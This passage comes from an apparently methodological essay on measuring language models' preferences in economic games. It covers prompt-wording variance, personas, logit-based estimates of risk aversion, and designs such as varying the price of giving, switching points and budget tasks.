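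The rent answers are harder to interpret. Real landlords sometimes accept less money to keep a good tenant, and Gemma 3 may have drawn on that even though losing the tenant costs nothing in the prompt. One of the two rent prompts comes from a tenant who wants to know how large a reduction the landlord will probably offer. This calls for a prediction rather than a choice, so a model with no concern for the tenant could still predict 12%.

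Pooling the rent answers with the original zeros would produce a misleading estimate. Suppose that all 80 rent answers round to 10%, and that an analyst adds them to the 120 zeros and fits Cook and colleagues' utility function. The ratio (2α − 1)/λ, which had no finite estimate before, would then be about −12.5. The fitted model predicts an offer of zero in 71% of games and 10% in another 20%, regardless of the prompt. In this example, Gemma 3 always offers zero in one task and always 10% in the other, so the fit treats a difference between the two tasks as random noise.

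### Neutral rewordings

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tried to change the wording of the dictator game without changing the game. They wrote ten neutral instructions by hand because they doubted that a language model's paraphrases would be neutral. They gave each instruction ten times to each of eight models, all now old, at temperature 1. They then repeated the experiment with eight amounts, eight units and eight system prompts, which are the instructions a developer places before the conversation.

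Most models usually split the money equally. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku barely departed from an equal split in any condition, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini were much more erratic. Subtle differences in the instructions sharply changed Gemini's offers. Gemini also gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

"BTC" and "Bitcoin" are the same thing, so that difference is clearly an effect of wording. But as Einwiller and colleagues point out, tasks with different amounts are not exactly equivalent, and people tend to give away a smaller share when more money is at stake, whereas Gemini gave away a larger share.

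The experiment presents each of ten wordings ten times, so it is well suited to separating the variance between wordings from the variance between repetitions of the same wording. However, the published charts pool all 100 answers, so a model that answered each wording in ten different ways could look the same as a model that gave one fixed answer per wording.

Some tasks seem less sensitive to wording than others. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had five language models rewrite its prompts and compared the results using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient was 9.3% for a questionnaire about values and 2.5% for decisions in concrete scenarios. The lower figure is encouraging for research based on choices, although the five rewrites may have been quite similar to one another.

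The answer format can also matter. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* replaced free numerical answers with a list of 21 options, and the average answer changed by a statistically significant amount in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task. Some of these changes may have been small, because even a tiny shift can be statistically significant when answers hardly vary. GPT-4o, for example, gave away exactly $50 every time in the original dictator game.

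Wording can affect the estimated preference too. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) calculated how much models would pay for features such as a view, floor level and access to a club, then repeated the calculation with three paraphrases and both orders of the options. The estimates for Llama were the least robust. GPT-4o's were steadier, but in one run its estimated willingness to pay for floor level was close to zero.

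### Labels and listing order

Foster tested the effect of presentation alone by giving models twelve versions of each matching pennies prompt. The versions used three pairs of letters as names for the actions. Within each pair, Foster swapped which letter named which action and which action came first. The payoffs and the rest of the wording stayed the same, so all twelve versions posed the same choice.

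With these prompts, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action 1,440 times in the symmetric game. It gave the same answer each time it received a given prompt, even at a temperature of 1, so all the variance was between prompts. The other models did nearly the same when they reasoned first. Qwen3.8 chose the first-listed action 1,432 times and Nemotron 1,438 times, while three commercial models chose it in 348 to 355 of 360 replies.

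Presentation also affected immediate answers when the prizes were unequal. Foster reports how often each of the twelve prompts produced each action, which makes it possible to split the variance. In these examples, the action called Top pays the matching player extra if the other player chooses Left.

| Model and side | Size of the enlarged prize | Pooled share | Range across the 12 prompts | Variance between prompts |
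|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, wants to match | Twice the other matching prize | 50% chose Top | 0 to 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4, wants to differ | Four times the other matching prize | 40% chose Left | 2.5 to 97.5% | 61% |
| Qwen3.8, wants to match | Twice the other matching prize | 67% chose Top | 45 to 92.5% | 10% |

The pooled 50% in the first row is again an average of constant answers. Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action every time, even when the other action offered the larger prize. When the enlarged prize was four times the other, it usually outweighed the effect of position, and Gemma 4 chose Top in at least 90% of replies to eleven of the twelve prompts.

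The letters used as labels also affected the answers. In the second row, Gemma 4 chose Left in 97.5% of replies when Left was labeled Q and in 10% or fewer when it was labeled F, whichever action came first. Across all of Foster's matching pennies games with immediate answers, Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labeled Z than when it was labeled W.

When the models reasoned first, listing order mattered mainly in games where the payoffs gave them no reason to prefer either action. If reversing a menu reverses a model's choice, then probably either the two options are close in value for that model or their values have little effect on its choice. Averaging over both orders of every menu cancels the effect of position. But a user's single prompt lists the options in only one order, so position can still affect the answer, and repeating the prompt may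 always give the same answer.

### Personas

Researchers often try to get more varied answers by asking a model to play different people. Cook and colleagues took 60 fictional Americans from an Nvidia dataset and ran about 25,000 dictator-game prompts on each of seven models. The personas and where their descriptions appeared in the prompt explained about 65% of the variance in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the other six.

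A persona can also change the reasons a model gives for its offer without changing the offer much. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant named Kathleen, offered 45% and cited her professional values as the reason.

Moving the persona description between the system prompt and the user's message changed Gemma 3's average offer by 18.5 percentage points. The personas had much less influence in a job-search game used to infer patience from the wages a model accepts, where they explained only about 1% of the variance in Gemma 3's results.

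Gemma 3's own preference is hard to infer from this spread. It offered nothing without a persona, and its offers with personas depended on which people the researchers had included. A sample with more business graduates or fewer secretaries could have produced a different spread. The experiment measures how strongly Gemma 3 responds to descriptions of people, rather than how much weight it puts on another player's money when it has no persona.

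The spread also does not show how real people with those characteristics would behave. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from real participants in a European survey, each with 31 details such as country, age, health and personal values. They then compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with those of the people described. On a scale where the total variance of the human answers is 1, the variance explained by the details was 0.192 for the people, 0.468 for GPT-5-mini and 0.617 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They call this over-determination, because the description determines the model's answer much more than the person's.

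Even at temperature zero, without random draws, Gemini's answers had 87% as much variance as the human answers. But they correlated at only 0.28 with the answers of the people it was imitating, compared with 0.44 for a simple regression using the same details.

The spread also depends on how much the researcher writes about each persona. When Suchecki and Florès removed the three details that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers to each question, the variance explained by the persona fell by nearly half, from 0.427 to 0.230.

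Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, ask whether researchers could use human data to choose better personas. They imagine a $20 dictator game in which people offer between $6 and $9. Telling a model to pick a random number from 6 to 9 would reproduce those offers, but the instruction would make no sense in a $5 game. Telling it to be "self-interested but fair" might work in both.

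Their method starts with a set of persona prompts based on a theory of behaviour. It then finds the weights w_θ that make the combined answers as close as possible to the human ones:

minimize d(P_human, Σ_θ w_θ P_θ)

Here P_θ is the distribution of the model's answers under persona θ, and d measures the distance between two distributions. The researchers then test the weighted personas on a different game. In one application, they gave GPT-4o personas that thought different numbers of steps ahead and fitted the weights to the choices of fewer than 200 people in a single game. Across 1,500 new games, the personas on average assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the actions people chose as GPT-4o did without a persona. Personas based on historical figures or personality types sometimes matched one game but failed on others.

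This is good evidence that carefully chosen personas can help predict people's behaviour. It doesn't show GPT-4o's own preferences, because the weights come from human data. Suppose a model always offers nothing when told to be selfish and always offers half when told to be fair. Weighting the two prompts at 40% and 60% would reproduce a group in which 40% of people keep everything and the rest share equally. All of the spread would come from the weights, because the model's answer to each prompt never varies.

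*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* recommends leaving personas out unless the research question requires them. That is good advice for measuring a model's default behaviour. But when a shopping agent receives a profile of its customer, the researcher may need to measure how the agent responds to that profile.

### When rewordings count as repeated measurements

Rewordings count as repeated measurements of a preference only if they pose the same choice. The payoffs, the other party, the stated goal and the relevant facts must stay the same, and every version must ask for a choice rather than a prediction. Foster's changes of letter and order meet this condition, so the differences they cause are prompt variance. A researcher should separately estimate the differences between player and adviser versions, or between landlord and currency trader versions, before deciding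 whether to pool the answers.

Equivalent prompts are hard to write. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used three descriptions of a bluffing game that were meant to be equivalent. Only one contained the word "bluff" and a worked example of bluffing, while the other two displayed the range of legal claims more prominently. The first version of the paper reported that the models never bluffed under those two descriptions. The corrected version traced this result to an error in the analysis, so a constant answer can come from the researcher's code.

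A rewording can also change what is being offered. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* tested a longer description of a harbour view, with a mention of beautiful boats belonging to famous people. A model that paid more for that view wouldn't be inconsistent, because the description makes the view more attractive.

Once the wordings are equivalent, using more of them usually improves an estimate more than repeating a few. If B is the variance between wordings and W is the average variance within them, the standard error of the average answer from k randomly chosen wordings, each repeated n times, is

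√(B/k + W/(kn))

In the four-wording example, B is 237.5 and W is 362.5. If those figures are typical, asking each of four wordings 25 times gives a standard error of about $7.90, while asking each of 100 wordings once gives about $2.40 with the same number of requests. At temperature zero, W is zero, so repeating a wording doesn't reduce the error.

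## Reading the strength of a preference from the model's internal scores

At temperature zero, repeating a prompt adds no information about the model's preference. But the model scores every option before the software picks the top token, and the gap between the scores shows how close the other option came to being picked. A researcher who runs an open-weight model can read that gap directly. Buchanan and Foster used it to estimate how risk-averse seven such models are.

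### Softmax as a random utility model

Their method starts from a mathematical equivalence. Suppose each token's value is its logit plus a random shock:

U_i = u_i + Tε_i

Here T is the temperature and the ε_i are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution. If a chooser always takes the token with the highest U, the probability that she takes token i equals its softmax probability. To prove this, Buchanan and Foster hold ε_i fixed, multiply the probabilities that each other token has a lower U, and average over the distribution of ε_i. The result is the standard discrete choice model that Daniel McFadden set out in 1972.

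Economists have to infer the fixed part of a person's utility from the person's choices. In an open-weight model, that part is the logit, which researchers can read from a single run on the prompt.

The next step is an assumption. Buchanan and Foster suppose that the logit of a label such as "A" follows the value of the portfolio it stands for:

u = κV + ζ, with V = μ − βR and R = σ² + μ²

The scale κ is the number of logit units that one unit of value is worth, and ζ is a constant that all the labels in a prompt share. The formula for V describes a chooser who values a return of x at x − βx², because the average of x is μ and the average of x² is σ² + μ². When we subtract one option's logit from the other's, ζ cancels:

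Δu = κ(Δμ − βΔR)

### Estimating β from answers that never change

Take the menu with portfolio A (5% return, 10% standard deviation) and portfolio B (12% return, 20% standard deviation). Buchanan and Foster's estimates use percentage points, so R is 10² + 5² = 125 for A and 20² + 12² = 544 for B. B offers 7 points more return and 419 more R, so the gap in its favour is κ(7 − 419β). A chooser prefers B if β is below 7/419, or 0.0167. (With returns written as fractions, the same dividing line is 1.67.)

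One gap can't determine both κ and β, but two can. Suppose a model's gap in favour of B is 2.4525 on this menu, and 0.6525 when B's expected return falls to 8%. B then offers 3 points more return and 339 more R, which gives two equations:

7κ − 419κβ = 2.4525

3κ − 339κβ = 0.6525

The solution is κ = 0.5 and κβ = 0.0025, so β is 0.0025/0.5 = 0.005.

At temperature zero, this model would answer B both times. Those two answers would show only that β is below 0.0088 and would give no information about κ. The logit gaps give exact values for both β and κ, although the choice never changed.

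With hundreds of menus, Buchanan and Foster fit a regression of the gap on the differences in return and risk:

Δu = θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR

The slope on return estimates κ, and β is the ratio −θ₂/θ₁. Multiplying every logit by ten would multiply κ by ten and leave β unchanged.

### Mirrored menus

The label or position of an option also affects its logit. For Llama 3.1 8B, Buchanan and Foster estimate that the option labelled A has an average advantage of 0.172. Their estimates of κ and β imply a gap of only 0.123 in favour of the riskier portfolio on the menu above. The model should therefore favour A by about 0.050 when A is the safer portfolio and by about 0.295 when A is the riskier one. At temperature zero it would answer "A" in both cases, so swapping the labels would change which portfolio it chooses.

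Buchanan and Foster therefore present every menu in both orders and take half the difference between the two gaps, each measured as A minus B:

Δz = ½(Δu − Δu_mirror)

Taking half the difference between the two orders cancels the label's advantage, which has the same sign in both, and keeps the difference in value, which changes sign. In this example Δz is ½(0.050 − 0.295), which gives the gap of 0.123 in favour of the riskier portfolio.

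The correction still works when the label advantage varies from menu to menu, provided it is the same in both orders of a given pair. The advantage varies a great deal. When the two portfolios were identical, Qwen 3 14B's scores for A and B differed by at least 7.7 on average, compared with an average label advantage of 1.38 on the menus used for estimation.

Position also decided some choices. On a separate set of menus where one portfolio offered more return for more risk, the seven models picked the same label in both orders 14% of the time. In those cases, a single greedy answer would not have shown the model's risk preference.

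### The design and the estimates

Buchanan and Foster combined 17 expected returns, from 2% to 18%, with ten standard deviations, from 10% to 55%, to make 170 portfolios. They left out pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. From the remaining pairs, an algorithm chose 680 menus with large differences in return and risk that didn't simply rise together. If return and risk always differed in the same proportion, the regression couldn't separate their effects, just as dictator-game offers can't separate a dislike of inequality from the scale of the noise.

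In the table, the last two columns apply the estimates to the menu above, after removing the effect of position.

| Model | κ | β | Gap in favour of the riskier portfolio | Chance of choosing it at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.0045 | 7.60 | 99.95% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.0033 | 3.55 | 97% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.0031 | 1.78 | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.0079 | 0.92 | 72% |
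| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.0048 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.0114 | 0.22 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.0091 | 0.12 | 53% |

All seven models are risk averse, because every β is positive, but they still favour the riskier portfolio on this menu because every β is below 0.0167. Without position effects, they would all give the same answer at temperature zero, even though Gemma 4 favours that portfolio overwhelmingly and Llama 3.1 8B is close to indifferent.

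Most of the difference between those two models comes from κ. The riskier portfolio's V is higher by 5.1 points for Gemma 4 and 3.2 points for Llama, a ratio of only 1.6, while Gemma 4's κ is 38 times Llama's. A model can therefore have a wide logit gap because its scores respond sharply to any difference in value, even if it doesn't give unusually high weight to return or unusually low weight to risk.

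Buchanan and Foster also tested the estimator on a case with a known answer. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if β were 0.0001 and 0.0045, then measured β on menus that weren't used in training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.004560. They state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the standard errors they report (0.000003 and 0.000017) place both outside. The estimates still differ little from the targets in absolute terms. The test shows that the method recovers β when a model has been trained so that its logits follow the formula, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary model's logits do.

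### Why temperature drops out, and what closed models require

The software divides the logits by the temperature after the model computes them. Buchanan and Foster's regression uses the logits from before that division, so the temperature setting does not affect the estimates or their precision.

For closed models, Buchanan and Foster usually had only the sampled answers. The log-odds of sampling A are the logit gap divided by the temperature, so β is still a ratio of two slopes. But they had to estimate the probabilities by asking repeatedly, and at temperature zero there are no probabilities to estimate. They set the temperature and top-p to 1 and gave five closed models 400 menus in both orders, with 20 requests for each version. This took 16,000 requests per model, compared with 1,360 readings for an open-weight model. All five models were risk averse, with β between about 0.004 and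 0.007.

The information in a sampled answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing A. This product is 0.25 for an even split and 0.0005 for a gap as wide as Gemma 4's, where 20 answers would be identical 99% of the time. For a gap as small as Llama 3.1 8B's, each answer carries more information, but the split is so close to even that a researcher would need about 1,000 answers to that one menu to be reasonably sure which portfolio the model favoured. Pooling hundreds of menus makes it feasible to estimate β, unless the choices separate completely.

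Some closed services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax probabilities, instead of logits. These work just as well for this purpose. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that they differ from the logits by a constant, which cancels when we take the gap between two scores.

However, a service may return log-probabilities only for the most likely tokens. When a possible answer was missing from OpenAI's list of 20, that paper gave it the lowest log-probability on the list. This overstates the missing answer's probability, so for a very strong preference the method gives only a lower limit on the gap.

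In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) obtained log-probabilities from four models in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 families by turning reasoning off. Buchanan and Foster, by contrast, write that OpenAI's service exposes no log-probabilities.

Access to log-probabilities has since narrowed. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can't request them unless they set reasoning to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, so the method may still work on them, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra don't. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability field as always empty. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why the field had stopped working and was told that, by design, the service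 no longer returns log-probabilities for Gemini 3 models.

### Are logits utilities?

The random utility representation is exact for any text a model writes, so its exactness alone is no evidence that logits measure value. For example, when a model is about to write either "Queens" or "New York City" as Richard Feynman's birthplace, we can describe its logits as utilities with Gumbel shocks, but nobody would conclude that it prefers Queens.

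The regressions provide better evidence. Differences in return and risk explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the seven models' position-corrected gaps. That is a close fit for a formula with only two slopes, so the scores probably have something to do with how the models weigh risk against return.

The fit was looser on menus drawn at random from the same pool, where the formula explained 48% to 71%. Some of this drop is expected, because random menus have smaller differences for the formula to explain. But κ also rose for every model, by 7% to 47%, and it should have stayed the same if logits rose linearly with value. This could be because the logit gap levels off when one portfolio is much better than the other.

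The estimates of β changed by at most 12% because whatever changed κ mostly cancelled out of the ratio. The logits are therefore better suited to estimating the trade-off between risk and return than to giving a single figure for how intense a model's preferences are.

### Residuals that are not noise

In a study of people, mood, inattention and chance contribute to the gap between the data and the fitted line. An open-weight model gives the same logits for the same prompt, apart from rounding, so any larger gap means the formula has left something out. The model's preference might depend on the ratio of return to risk, for instance, or on whether a number is round. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat these gaps, or residuals, as a check on the formula rather than as sampling error.

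*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* takes a similar view of greedy choices. It fits a random utility model to choices made at temperature zero and treats the model's random shock as unobserved variation between dilemmas, not between repeated answers to one dilemma. This is coherent, but the estimated noise then measures how badly the utility function fits, and it would be zero if the function predicted every choice.

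An estimate with a small standard error can therefore still change a lot when the wording changes. Ministral's β was 0.0114 with a standard error of 0.0003, but it fell to 0.0043 under both of the alternative wordings that Buchanan and Foster tried. Llama 3.1 8B's β was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0002 with the second (almost indifferent to risk) and 0.0058 with the third. Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Ministral is the most risk-averse of the seven models only with the original wording.

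Fu and colleagues found that rounding matters most for near ties. In the "know" and "have" example from Yuan and colleagues, rounding changed the logit gap from 0.125 to almost zero. That change is as large as Llama's margin on the worked menu. Errors of this size should largely average out over 680 menus, but they could reverse the sign of a single reading.

### Answers without reasoning

The one-token method measures what a model favours before it has reasoned. Buchanan and Foster argue that this is the right thing to measure when someone delegates a decision to a model with incomplete instructions and the model answers directly. The method is a weaker guide to what an agent will choose if it reasons before buying.

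In a robustness check, they asked four of the models to explain their reasoning first. κ rose in all four, so the choices became more deterministic. β fell by more than 40% for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral, and rose by about a quarter for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B. Average position bias grew in all four. Herr and colleagues had found that reasoning reduced the biases of three of the four older models they tested, so the effect of reasoning on bias seems to depend on the model and the task.

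When a model reasons before answering, its final logits mostly reflect its consistency with the conclusion it has just written, so measuring its preference requires sampling many chains of reasoning. Suppose 60% of a model's chains conclude that B is better and 40% favour A, and the model then gives its conclusion a probability of 99.9%. After any one chain, the logit gap between the labels is 6.9 in favour of the option that chain chose. Over all chains, the odds are only 3 to 2 in favour of B, which is a gap of about 0.4.

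Even without reasoning, a model may not start its reply with the answer. It might begin with a pleasantry or a refusal, for example. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities were a poor guide to the answers that instruction-tuned models wrote out in full. Writing the start of the reply for the model reduces the problem. This raised Gemma 2 9B's average accuracy by 25.9 percentage points in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025).

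Buchanan and Foster did the same with "I choose Option" for the open-weight models. Llama 3.1 70B still put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the labels, which the gap between A and B does not include.

### Offers that take several tokens

A stated offer has no single logit, but a researcher can compute its probability from the scores of its tokens. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, did this for models asked to pick a random whole number. For each number, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of its tokens, then multiplied the result by the probability that the model stops there:

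P(n) = Σ_spellings [Π_i P(token i | prompt and earlier tokens)] × P(stop)

Without the last factor, the probability of "1" would include answers that go on to become "17". The sum covers two spellings of each number, with and without a space in front, because they are different tokens in many vocabularies. For numbers up to 100, this takes at most 200 short runs of the model and no sampling. In one check against 5,000 sampled answers, the most common number had a calculated probability of 57.9% and made up 58.7% of the samples.

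Montero-Porras and colleagues used a similar calculation in games where a player takes or contributes between 0 and 30 tokens of a shared resource. They could measure how much a pre-filled default raised the probability of a particular number without drawing repeated samples. Because they saw only the model's five most probable tokens at each step, they excluded cases where the valid answers they could see had a combined probability below 90%.

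The same issue arises with labels that are whole words. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) summed the log-probabilities of the tokens in "SUPPORTS" and "REFUTES". In rare cases, the word with the more likely first token was less likely overall.

Temperature no longer has a simple effect on these totals, because it acts at every token. The model in the earlier example writes its offers one digit at a time, and at temperature 1 it offers $40 with probability 0.22, $45 with 0.18 and $50 with 0.35. This makes $50 1.6 times as likely as $40. If each offer were a single token, halving the temperature would raise that ratio to 2.5. Here the ratio falls to 1.3, because a lower temperature favours "4" over "5" as the first digit, and then "0" over "5" as the second. Researchers should therefore compute the probabilities of whole offers from unscaled logits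 rather than correct for temperature afterwards.

Gemma 3's weights are open, so a researcher could apply this calculation to its constant offers of zero in the dictator game. For the prompts that didn't ask for a rationale, the probability of each offer would show whether offering 10% of the pot was nearly as likely as offering nothing or practically impossible. In Cook and colleagues' utility function, the log-odds between those two offers would give a finite value for (2α − 1)/λ, which the zeros alone could not, but would still not separate α from λ.

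## Ways of asking that do not depend on repeated sampling

In the ordinary dictator game, the other player always receives exactly what the giver gives up. A researcher can vary these terms and look for the point where the model's answer changes, which works even at temperature zero. Repeating the question or raising the temperature leaves the terms the same.

### Changing the price of giving

Suppose that the other player receives m dollars for every dollar the giver gives up. If the giver hands over a share x of the pot, she keeps 1 − x and the other player gets mx. While she is ahead, Cook and colleagues' utility function, in which α is the weight on being ahead, becomes

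v(x) = (1 − x) − α[(1 − x) − mx]

Giving up one more unit costs her one unit of money and narrows the gap by 1 + m units, so it raises her utility if

α > 1/(1 + m)

A giver above that threshold keeps giving until both players have the same amount, at x = 1/(1 + m). When m = 1, this is the ordinary game, where the threshold is 1/2 and the split is even. When m = 4, the threshold drops to 0.2, and she gives $20 out of $100, which leaves both players with $80.

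A model that gives nothing at m = 1 and $20 at m = 4 therefore has an α between 0.2 and 0.5. Two answers at temperature zero are enough to show this, whereas Gemma 3's 120 zeros gave only the upper limit. To narrow the range, the researcher can pick a multiplier whose threshold falls in the middle, such as an m of about 1.86, which gives a threshold of 0.35.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, wrote prompts that could serve this purpose. They told Llama 3.1 8B to choose a whole number x, keep $100 minus x, and pass on 4x in one version and 0.25x in another. They also tried multipliers of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10. Together with the ordinary game, these put the thresholds for α at 0.09, 0.2, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.91. They used the prompts to show that altering the model's internal activity could make it more or less generous,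 but the same prompts would bracket α for an unaltered model.

The amount given is informative too. The table shows what different players would give out of $100.

| Player | m = 0.25 | m = 1 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| α = 0.3 | $0 | $0 | $20 |
| α = 0.6 | $0 | $50 | $20 |
| α = 0.9 | $80 | $50 | $20 |
| Wants the largest total for both players | $0 | any amount | $100 |
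| Always writes "50" | $50 | $50 | $50 |

In the ordinary game, the players with α = 0.6 and α = 0.9 give the same answer as a player that writes "50" out of habit. At m = 4, giving $50 would leave the giver with $50 and the other player with $200, which nobody who dislikes inequality would choose. Changing the price of giving therefore helps interpret constant even splits as well as constant zeros.

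Instead of sampling answers, Zhang and colleagues took the ten most likely next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, and calculated the average gift from their probabilities. In the ordinary game, with no persona, it was 46.4% of the pot. But an average isn't suitable for bracketing α. At m = 4, a model that gave nothing with probability 80% and everything with probability 20% would average $20, the same as one that always equalised. Using the most likely amount avoids this problem, and using the whole distribution is better still.

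With token probabilities at two prices, a researcher can also separate α from the noise scale λ. In the random utility model, the log-odds of giving 10% of the pot rather than nothing are 0.1 × [α(1 + m) − 1]/λ. If these log-odds were −6 at m = 1 and +7.5 at m = 4, solving the two equations would give α = 0.3 and λ = 0.0067.

All of this assumes that α and λ don't change with the price and that the model takes the multiplier into account. A model that overlooked the "4" in "4x" would give the same answer at every price, and the researcher might mistake this for a firm preference. The researcher can check for this by asking the model, in a separate prompt, how much each player would end up with.

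### Finding a switching point

The simplest way to find a switching point is to ask for it. Zhang and colleagues told Llama to play the responder in an ultimatum game over $100 and name the smallest amount it would accept. A responder with a weight w on being behind accepts a share s if s is at least w/(1 + 2w), so a stated minimum of s* implies

w = s*/(1 − 2s*)

A responder whose minimum is $20 would refuse $19, so w is between 0.31 and 0.33. One deterministic answer can therefore give a narrow range for w, except near the ends of the scale. A minimum of $1 shows only that w is at most about 0.01, and a minimum of $50 only that it is at least 24.5.

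The estimate assumes that the model would act on its stated minimum when given a real offer, which a researcher can check by offering $19 and $21. Corazzini and colleagues instead inferred the minimum from the model's decisions. They made each offer to Gemma-7B 100 times at temperature 1 and took the lowest one it accepted more than half the time. The model accepted every positive offer, so testing smaller offers, such as 1 unit out of 100, would have narrowed the range for w more than the repetitions did.

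If a chooser never makes mistakes, seven yes-or-no questions can locate a switching point between $0 and $100 to within a dollar, because each answer halves the range. But one early wrong answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half. Asking about a full schedule of offers takes more requests but is less affected by occasional errors.

Cook and colleagues used such schedules to measure patience. Their prompt describes an unemployed worker who each day receives a benefit b and a wage offer drawn from a normal distribution with a stated mean and standard deviation. If she accepts, she earns that wage every day from then on. If she refuses, she gets another offer the next day. Each day she has a small chance of dying. Her stated goal is to maximize her lifetime income. A patient worker holds out for a higher wage.

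The discount factor δ (which Cook and colleagues call β) is the value today of a dollar tomorrow, including the risk of dying first. The lowest wage worth accepting, w*, satisfies

w* − b = [δ/(1 − δ)] × E[max(w − w*, 0)]

The left side is the income she loses tonight by refusing w*. The right side is the discounted value of the chance that tomorrow's offer w is better. If the benefit is 150 and wages have a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 50, a model that refuses 200 and accepts 220 has a δ between 0.71 and 0.86.

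For each set of terms, Cook and colleagues fitted a rule with one acceptance rate below the switching point and another above it. This allows for what economists call a trembling hand, an occasional choice that goes against the chooser's own rule. They counted a switching point as real if it met three criteria:

1. The rule with a switch described the answers better than a single acceptance rate, after a penalty for its extra parameters.
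2. The acceptance rate was higher above the switching point than below it.
3. The model made errors less than half the time on each side.

They admit that the third criterion is largely a matter of taste. Even a switching point that met all three criteria didn't always yield a discount factor. For example, a model that accepts wages below the benefit makes the left side of the equation negative, and no δ between 0 and 1 can produce that. The table shows how many experiments reached each stage, judging by the number in their regressions.

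| Model | Switching point found | Discount factor found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1,080 | 874 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1,044 | 626 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1,030 | 736 |
| Phi 4 | 1,029 | 700 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 758 | 324 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 618 | 273 |
| OLMo 2 | 226 | 186 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 134 | practically none |

Gemma 3 passed nearly every time, so 1,080 is probably close to the total for each model. Gemma 3, whose dictator-game answers could not be used for estimation, was therefore the easiest model to measure once the terms varied.

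The discount factors are harder to believe. They averaged between 0.2 and 0.8, and for most models their standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.3 even within one version of the prompt. In the job-search version, a worker with a δ of 0.8 would value a dollar a month away at about a tenth of a cent. A higher risk of death should also make a worker settle for less, but it had no clear effect on the switching points of seven models and raised OLMo 2's.

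This may be because the models follow a rule of thumb, such as accepting any wage above the average. In the example above, that rule gives a δ of 0.71. If the standard deviation of wages were 20 instead of 50, the same rule would give 0.86. The schedule of offers locates the switching point well, but turning that point into a measure of patience requires assuming that the model solves the worker's problem correctly.

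### Budget tasks

In a budget task, the chooser divides a fixed number of points between two goods with different prices. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 such tasks, with 100 points in each and random prices. In the version about other people's money, one good was a payment to the chooser and the other a payment to a stranger. They fitted the function

U = [ax^ρ + (1 − a)y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where x is the chooser's payment, y is the stranger's, a is the weight on the chooser's own payment, and ρ describes how readily she trades one for the other. Unlike the straight lines of the inequality model, this function can make an offer of 30% or 40% the best one.

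Two deterministic answers can identify both parameters. Suppose a model keeps 60 points and gives 40 when each point given brings the stranger one point, then keeps 43 and gives 57 when each brings two. Only an *a* of about 0.55 and a ρ of about 0.5 fit both answers.

The other 23 tasks test whether any function of this general kind fits the choices. Suppose a chooser buys 20 units of A and 40 of B when A costs one point and B costs two, then 40 of A and 20 of B when the prices are reversed. Each time she spends 100 points on one bundle when she could have bought the other for 80, so her two choices contradict each other. The consistency score, called the critical cost efficiency index, is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which no such contradictions remain. It is 0.8 in this example and 1 for a perfectly consistent chooser.

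At temperature zero, GPT-3.5's average scores were between 0.997 and 0.999 in the four areas that Chen and colleagues tested, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people. To make sure that the model wasn't just repeating certain choices, they also checked whether it bought less of a good when the price rose. The correlation between relative quantities and relative prices was between −0.95 and −0.99.

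A model that always wrote "50 points each" would pass both checks. Fifty points buy less of a good when its price rises, so this model would have a correlation of −1 as well as a perfect consistency score. This habit can be detected from the parameter ρ, which is exactly zero when budget shares are constant. GPT-3.5's estimates were between 0.47 and 0.52, which means it put more than half its points into the cheaper good.

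Budget tasks are a good remedy for answers stuck at the ends of a scale if the model understands the prices. When Chen and colleagues replaced "1 point = X units" with "Y points = 1 unit", GPT-3.5's average consistency score for dividing money with a stranger fell from 0.997 to 0.698. Replacing the free choice of amounts with a list of 11 options cut it to 0.871. They sensibly didn't estimate preferences from either version. Newer models may handle the second wording better, but the test is easy to repeat.

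### Willingness to pay from many menus

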